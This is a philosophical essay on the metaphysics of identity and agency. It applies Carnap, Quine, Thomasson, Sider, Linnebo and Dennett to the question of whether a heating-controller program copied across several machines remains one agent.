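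## Explaining identity by rules, frameworks and patterns

Even if we leave self-identity unexplained, we can ask what we commit ourselves to by saying that one controller ran on both A and B. The engineer already accepts machines, files and runs. Several philosophers have tried to show that accepting a controller as well commits her to little or nothing more. They keep both objects and identity, and hope to avoid only the assumption of additional objects.

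### Questions inside and outside a framework

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) for people who used numbers in their work but were uneasy about believing in them. He argued that to talk about a new kind of entity, we first set up a *linguistic framework*, a system of new expressions with rules for their use. The framework needs a general word for the kind, such as "number", and variables that take the new entities as values. Names alone aren't enough, since someone can say "I have ten fingers" without accepting numbers as objects.

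Carnap called a question *internal* if it arises within a framework, whose rules show how to answer it. We find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk by looking, and whether there is a prime number above a hundred by calculating. An *external* question is about the system as a whole, such as whether there are really numbers or material things. Carnap thought that being real, in the scientific sense, means having a place in the system. He concluded that we can't sensibly ask whether the system itself is real, and can only decide whether to use the framework's language.

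Efficiency and simplicity can guide that decision. For example, every measured length is a fraction, so no measurement would conflict with a physics that used only fractions for positions. But the diagonal of a square one metre wide would then have no exact length, and geometry would become very complicated. Carnap thought this made it advisable to adopt irrational numbers too, but he didn't consider it evidence that they exist.

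Suppose the engineer adopts the word "controller", with the rule that a controller continues wherever somebody resumes its saved file. "Is there a controller on machine B?" is then an internal question, which she can answer by checking what B is running. "Are there really controllers, in addition to the runs?" is an external question, and Carnap would treat it as a question about whether this way of talking is worth using.

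Carnap's approach also applies to the worry that an agent exists only as somebody's abstraction. He noted that the rules for talking about propositions never mention a person who thinks them, and inferred that propositions are not subjective. Similarly, if the rules for "controller" mention files and machines but not observers, whether B has a controller doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, even though people chose the rules. This argument is weaker for agency in general, because choosing a language is something agents do.

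### Quine's objection to the division

Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, took external questions to be about whole categories, and objected that what counts as a category depends on notation. Suppose the engineer reserves the letter *k* for controllers, a choice that changes nothing in the building. "Is there a *k*?" is then a category question, because it is about everything *k* can stand for. If she uses *x* for everything, she asks instead whether there is an *x* that is a controller, which has the same form as asking whether there is an *x* that is a heater.

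Quine also rejected the distinction between *analytic* truths, which hold because of what words mean, and *synthetic* truths, which hold because of facts. He thought Carnap needed this distinction. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that abandoning it blurs the supposed boundary between speculative metaphysics and natural science. If he is right, adopting the rule that controllers survive a pause is similar to accepting a claim about heat, in that we can revise either if doing so improves our theory as a whole.

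Giving up the distinction doesn't restore the old debates about what is really there, because Quine thought that doing so also leads towards pragmatism. In effect, he extended Carnap's practical considerations to science.

Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, thinks Quine was right to read external questions as category questions but wrong to say that they have trivial answers when asked internally. The example of controllers seems to support his view. If every computer were switched off, the engineer could fully understand the rules for "controller" and still find that nothing satisfied them.

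### Rules for using a word again

The American philosopher Amie Thomasson has developed Carnap's approach into a view she calls *easy ontology*. Thomasson, in *What Do Easy Inferences Get Us?*, describes two kinds of rule that govern a kind term K:

- *Application conditions* determine when we may use the word. Ks exist if and only if these conditions are fulfilled.
- *Co-application conditions* determine when we may use the word again for the same K.

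The rules allow very short arguments that things exist. If someone has five books, then the number of her books is five, and so there is at least one number. Similarly, if machine B is executing the heating program with a target and a log, then it is running a controller, and so there is a controller.

For Thomasson, a claim about what a thing can survive expresses a word's co-application conditions, the rules for when the word applies again to the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car crushed into a metal cube no longer exists, although the metal does. We know this because we know how to use the word "car", without discovering anything hidden in cars. Wiggins's account left open why a statue and its clay can match atom for atom and yet survive different things. Thomasson's view offers an answer, which is that the words "statue" and "clay" have different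 rules.

Sometimes the rules don't determine an answer. Thomasson asks how many words of a literary work an author could change without producing a different work. If ordinary usage doesn't determine this, there may be no exact number, and we can only decide how to use the word "work", perhaps differently for different purposes. English speakers have rarely needed a rule for copied controllers. An engineer tracing a faulty log entry might therefore count B's controller as the one from A, while a supplier who charges per controller might count two new ones. On Thomasson's view, neither has to be mistaken, as long as they don't combine their rules in one argument.

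That is easy to accept for a heating controller. It is harder to accept for a person facing fission, who wants to know whether she will survive and would hardly be satisfied to learn that speakers of her language haven't decided yet. Thomasson could say that no better answer exists, but the case shows how much we would have to give up to accept her view.

### Whether existence is that easy

In his review of Thomasson's *Ontology Made Easy*, Matti Eklund objects that knowing the rules for a word may entitle us to draw a conclusion without making the conclusion true. Suppose a philosopher we know to be very reliable tells us that there are no properties. We may then no longer be entitled to infer from "the house is red" that "the house has the property of being red". If other evidence can remove the entitlement, traditional metaphysical arguments still matter.

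Causes raise a further difficulty. Thomasson allows a new term only if it has no new implications that can be stated in the old vocabulary. She uses this condition to block an easy argument for God, who is supposed to have effects in the world. But Eklund points out that tables also have effects, and so do controllers. "The controller switched the heater on" seems to add a cause beyond the voltages.

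Thomasson answers that two causes don't compete if claims about one already imply claims about the other. This is plausible for the controller. Given what the circuit did, and what it would have done at other temperatures, nothing more has to happen for the controller to have switched the heater on. However, Eklund argues that this answer concerns what the world must be like for these claims to be true, so it requires more than rules about what speakers may infer.

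Raab (2021), in *The Unbearable Circularity of Easy Ontology*, argues that we can state application conditions for basic terms only circularly. The rule for "controller" uses the words "program" and "machine", which need rules of their own. Thomasson suggests that people can learn some words by being shown examples, though Eklund doubts that this works for basic logical words. The problem is more immediate for "agent", because a rule such as "whatever people treat as acting" already refers to agents.

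Otávio Bueno and Javier Cumpa accept that easy arguments show that *there are* certain things, but deny that those things must *exist*. They allow that existence might require something more, such as independence from minds. Thomasson replies that this requirement would also exclude books, money, mortgages and laws. She is willing to give up the word "exist" and say only what there is. The engineer could do the same, since she only needs there to be a controller on B.

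### Whether the world has joints

Sider objects to this approach. He writes that there is "a ready-made world" in which some concepts are objectively privileged because they match its structure. A description that uses other concepts can be true and still represent that structure badly. In *Writing the Book of the World*, he treats the charge that disputes about existence are merely verbal as itself a claim about how much structure reality has.

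The "day-run", which exists only while the office lights are on and the controller is running, illustrates the difference. Carnap could call the concept inconvenient, and Sider could add that it doesn't match any division in the world. But "controller" probably isn't one of the world's fundamental concepts either, so Sider's view helps the engineer only if some non-fundamental concepts match the world better than others.

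Sider proposed a language, *Ontologese*, in which "there is" has the privileged meaning by stipulation. The philosopher Eli Hirsch objected that his doubts about ordinary language apply equally to the words used to introduce Ontologese. Sider replied that he isn't trying to convert Carnap's followers, and that his defence succeeds only if the world has privileged structure. *Sider's Ontologese Introduction Instructions* (2018) argues that people whose language differed enough from Ontologese couldn't learn it from Sider's instructions.

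Commenters on the LessWrong post *We are confused about agency* had a similar dispute about agents. One argued that the separation between an agent and the world comes from how we frame our observations. Anyone who claims to see a separation is already using some model, they said, so nobody can observe one without an *ontology*, a scheme of the kinds of things there are.

Another contributor replied that this argument would eliminate all differences, not just those between agents and their surroundings. The bonds within a chair are stronger than those between the chair and the floor, and anyone who measured them closely enough would find the difference. Likewise, far more information flows within each commenter's brain than between the two of them. The first contributor agreed that models with such separations predict better, but held that we still can't infer from this what exists apart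 from every model.

Needing concepts to describe a gap doesn't mean that the gap depends on them. We need a unit to measure a room, but a room three times as long as it is wide has the same proportions in metres and in feet. The rest of the original claim is close to one of Carnap's external questions, and it applies to chairs as much as to agents.

The reply is limited because different quantities can have gaps in different places. Bond strengths distinguish machine A from the table it stands on, but they don't separate two controllers that share its processor. Separating the controllers would require looking at the flow of information, and someone has to decide that a gap in information flow is the one that matters for agents.

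### Thin objects

Gottlob Frege's rule that lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel suggests another way to obtain new objects. Every line is parallel to itself, so by the rule its direction is identical to itself, and therefore its direction exists. This method, which philosophers call *abstraction*, obtains directions from facts about lines alone.

In *Thin Objects* (2018), the philosopher Øystein Linnebo calls an object *thin* if its existence makes no substantial demand on the world. An object can also be thin relative to others, if its existence makes no substantial demand beyond theirs. For example, directions are thin relative to lines, because a world of parallel lines needs nothing added to it to have directions.

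Critics object that if "these lines have the same direction" only restates "these lines are parallel", it introduces no new object, and if it means more than that, the existence of directions is a further assumption. Linnebo answers that one fact can suffice for another even when the second involves objects that the first does not. This answer is consistent, but someone who thinks lines could have existed without directions will not accept that being parallel suffices for having the same direction.

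Rules of this form can also be contradictory. Frege introduced classes by a similar rule, under which the class of Fs is the class of Gs if and only if exactly the same things are F and G. Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from this rule using the class of all classes that don't belong to themselves, which would belong to itself if and only if it did not. Linnebo avoids the contradiction by introducing objects in stages. Each rule applies only to objects we already have, and the objects it introduces may lie outside the range of our earlier variables. A rule that obtains controllers from runs avoids this problem because the runs don't include controllers.

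Frege noticed that his rule doesn't determine whether the direction of the Earth's axis is England. It applies only when we describe both things as directions. A rule for "the agent of x" has the same gap.

### Linking runs by copied memory

To apply the method to the controller, we need a relation between stretches of execution. Let a, b and c again be the stretches on machines A, B and C, and call two stretches *linked* if one started from memory copied from the other. We also count each stretch as linked to itself:

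| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| **b** | Linked | Linked | Not linked |
| **c** | Linked | Not linked | Linked |

The relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, since b is linked to a and a is linked to c, but b isn't linked to c. If we used it in a rule like Frege's, b and c would each have the same agent as a but different agents from each other, which is the familiar contradiction from fission.

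We can make the relation transitive by counting two stretches as related if a chain of links connects them. All three stretches then belong to a single agent. At noon on Friday, this agent logs 18.4 °C on B and 16.9 °C on C. These readings don't contradict each other if we include the machine in the property, just as we earlier included the date. But if the engineer sets B's target to 18 °C and C's to 22 °C, the agent has different goals in different places and no way to coordinate them. And if a manufacturer starts every controller it sells from one memory file, they are all a single agent.

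To keep B and C apart, we have to remove at least one link. We could say that copying preserves an agent only if it produces a single continuation, which gives three agents. This is the non-branching condition again, and it still makes the controller's survival on B depend on what happens on C. David Lewis's answer, that two controllers shared their stages on A, doesn't work here because "the agent of a" requires exactly one agent for each stretch, and on Lewis's account a belongs to two.

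Thinness also doesn't determine which rule to use. There are five ways to group three stretches: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two. Each gives an equivalence relation, and so a set of objects that are thin relative to the runs. One of these groupings joins b and c but leaves out a. If the existence of such objects requires nothing beyond the runs, then all of them exist, and we still have to decide which are agents.

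### Patterns that shorten a description

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a reason to prefer some groupings to others. Dennett printed several computer-generated images of one design, black squares on a white background, with different amounts of random noise. The squares are obvious when there is little noise and vanish when there is enough. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

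Suppose an image has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the squares briefly and then record which dots are wrong. If each dot has probability e of being wrong, the best possible code needs on average about

> 900 × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)] bits

to record the errors:

| Chance that a dot is wrong | Bits needed to record the errors |
|---|---|
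| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Mentioning the squares makes the description of the image much shorter at 1% noise but saves nothing at 50%, when the image no longer contains that pattern. Describing the Game of Life in terms of gliders also shortens the description, and Dennett thought that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires does the same.

Two observers can also find different patterns in the same image. One may describe it with a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while the other uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Dennett held that neither has to be wrong. If so, two people could draw different boundaries around a controller and both could have found something real.

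James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A pattern must be *projectible*, meaning it supports predictions about cases beyond those we used to find it. It must also be indispensable for tracking at least one feature of the data. Both conditions concern what someone could do from some physically possible position, even if nobody occupies that position.

This test excludes some objects that the doctrine of temporal parts and the method of abstraction allow. One such object is made of the controller's stages on A followed by the stages of a toaster in another building. A joint description of the two is no shorter than separate descriptions, and the controller's behaviour doesn't help us predict the toaster's. The stages on A followed by those on B do better, because the old target and log help us predict what happens on B.

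A short joint description shows that things are alike or have a common history, which isn't enough for identity. Two copies of a novel compress well together, for example, but they are still two books. Suppose the log has 400 entries when the engineer copies it, and B and C then add 100 each. Recording the two logs separately takes 1,000 entries, but recording their common part once takes only 600. Compression therefore favours describing B and C together, but that doesn't make them identical.

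### Whether patterns need an observer

Real patterns partly answer the question of who an agent is an abstraction for. Whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical question, so the controller's pattern would be there even if nobody had noticed it. More knowledge wouldn't remove it either. One LessWrong contributor observed that an orange would still be there if we became certain about all its atoms. Likewise, someone who knew every voltage in machine B could still describe the heater's behaviour more briefly by mentioning a target of 20 °C.

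However, the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Changing the universal machine that interprets descriptions changes their lengths by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a year of heater signals, but it could decide the result for a short record. We also have to choose which data to describe. A list of voltages may compress differently from a list of temperatures, and the choice affects which objects we find.

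Ladyman and Ross can answer the objection that their reference to possible positions reintroduces an observer by saying that a position is only a place and a scale at which some physical system could gather information. A thermometer could occupy one, and it isn't an agent in any demanding sense. This seems to remove the circularity from the claim that patterns *exist*, but we still need a way to decide which real patterns to call agents. Compression alone isn't enough, because tides and crystals also compress well.

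### The self as a fiction

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity has a location but no mass or colour, and it is not one of the chair's atoms. Dennett called it a theorist's fiction. In his view, a self is the point around which the stories about a person hold together, whether she tells them or others do.

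Dennett imagined a machine that writes novels, one of which begins with the narrator introducing himself as Gilbert. Gilbert isn't the machine, and the machine needn't understand anything about him. Dennett then imagined putting the machine on wheels and giving it a camera, so that Gilbert's story begins to match what happens to the robot. He thought it would be a mistake to look inside the machine for the part that is Gilbert.

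This avoids one version of the regress, because a storyteller needn't already be a self. But the story may still need an audience, since marks on paper are a story about Gilbert only if somebody or something can read them that way.

It is less clear that a fiction can act. Sherlock Holmes can't switch on a heater. If the controller is fictional in the same way, something else must have warmed the room, presumably machine B. We would then have to say which physical thing acted, which brings back the problems of shared processors and replaced parts.

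Dennett's comparison to a centre of gravity suggests a better answer. We say that a van tipped over because its centre of gravity was too high. A point can't push anything, but the explanation is true because of how the van's mass was distributed. Similarly, "The controller switched the heater on" can be true because of what the circuit did and would have done at other temperatures.

Calling a centre of gravity a "fiction" is misleading, because an engineer can miscalculate where it is, whereas a novelist decides what is true of Holmes. *Real Patterns* contrasts useful abstract points, such as centres of gravity, with useless ones, such as the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock that Dennett had ever lost. Both points have definite locations, but only the centre of gravity helps us predict anything.

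A self-description can likewise be wrong about the system that produces it. If Gilbert never heats an empty room in the story, but the robot has just heated one, the story is wrong about the robot, even if it is consistent as a novel. We can therefore distinguish the character from the pattern of behaviour that the story is supposed to describe, and the agent, if there is one, is whatever has that pattern.

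After copying, there may be two stories that begin the same way and end differently. Readers might disagree about whether the stories have one hero or two, and the text might not settle it. That is not a flaw in a novel. But B and C control different heaters, and the engineer can find out which machine switched on which heater, whether she counts one hero or two.
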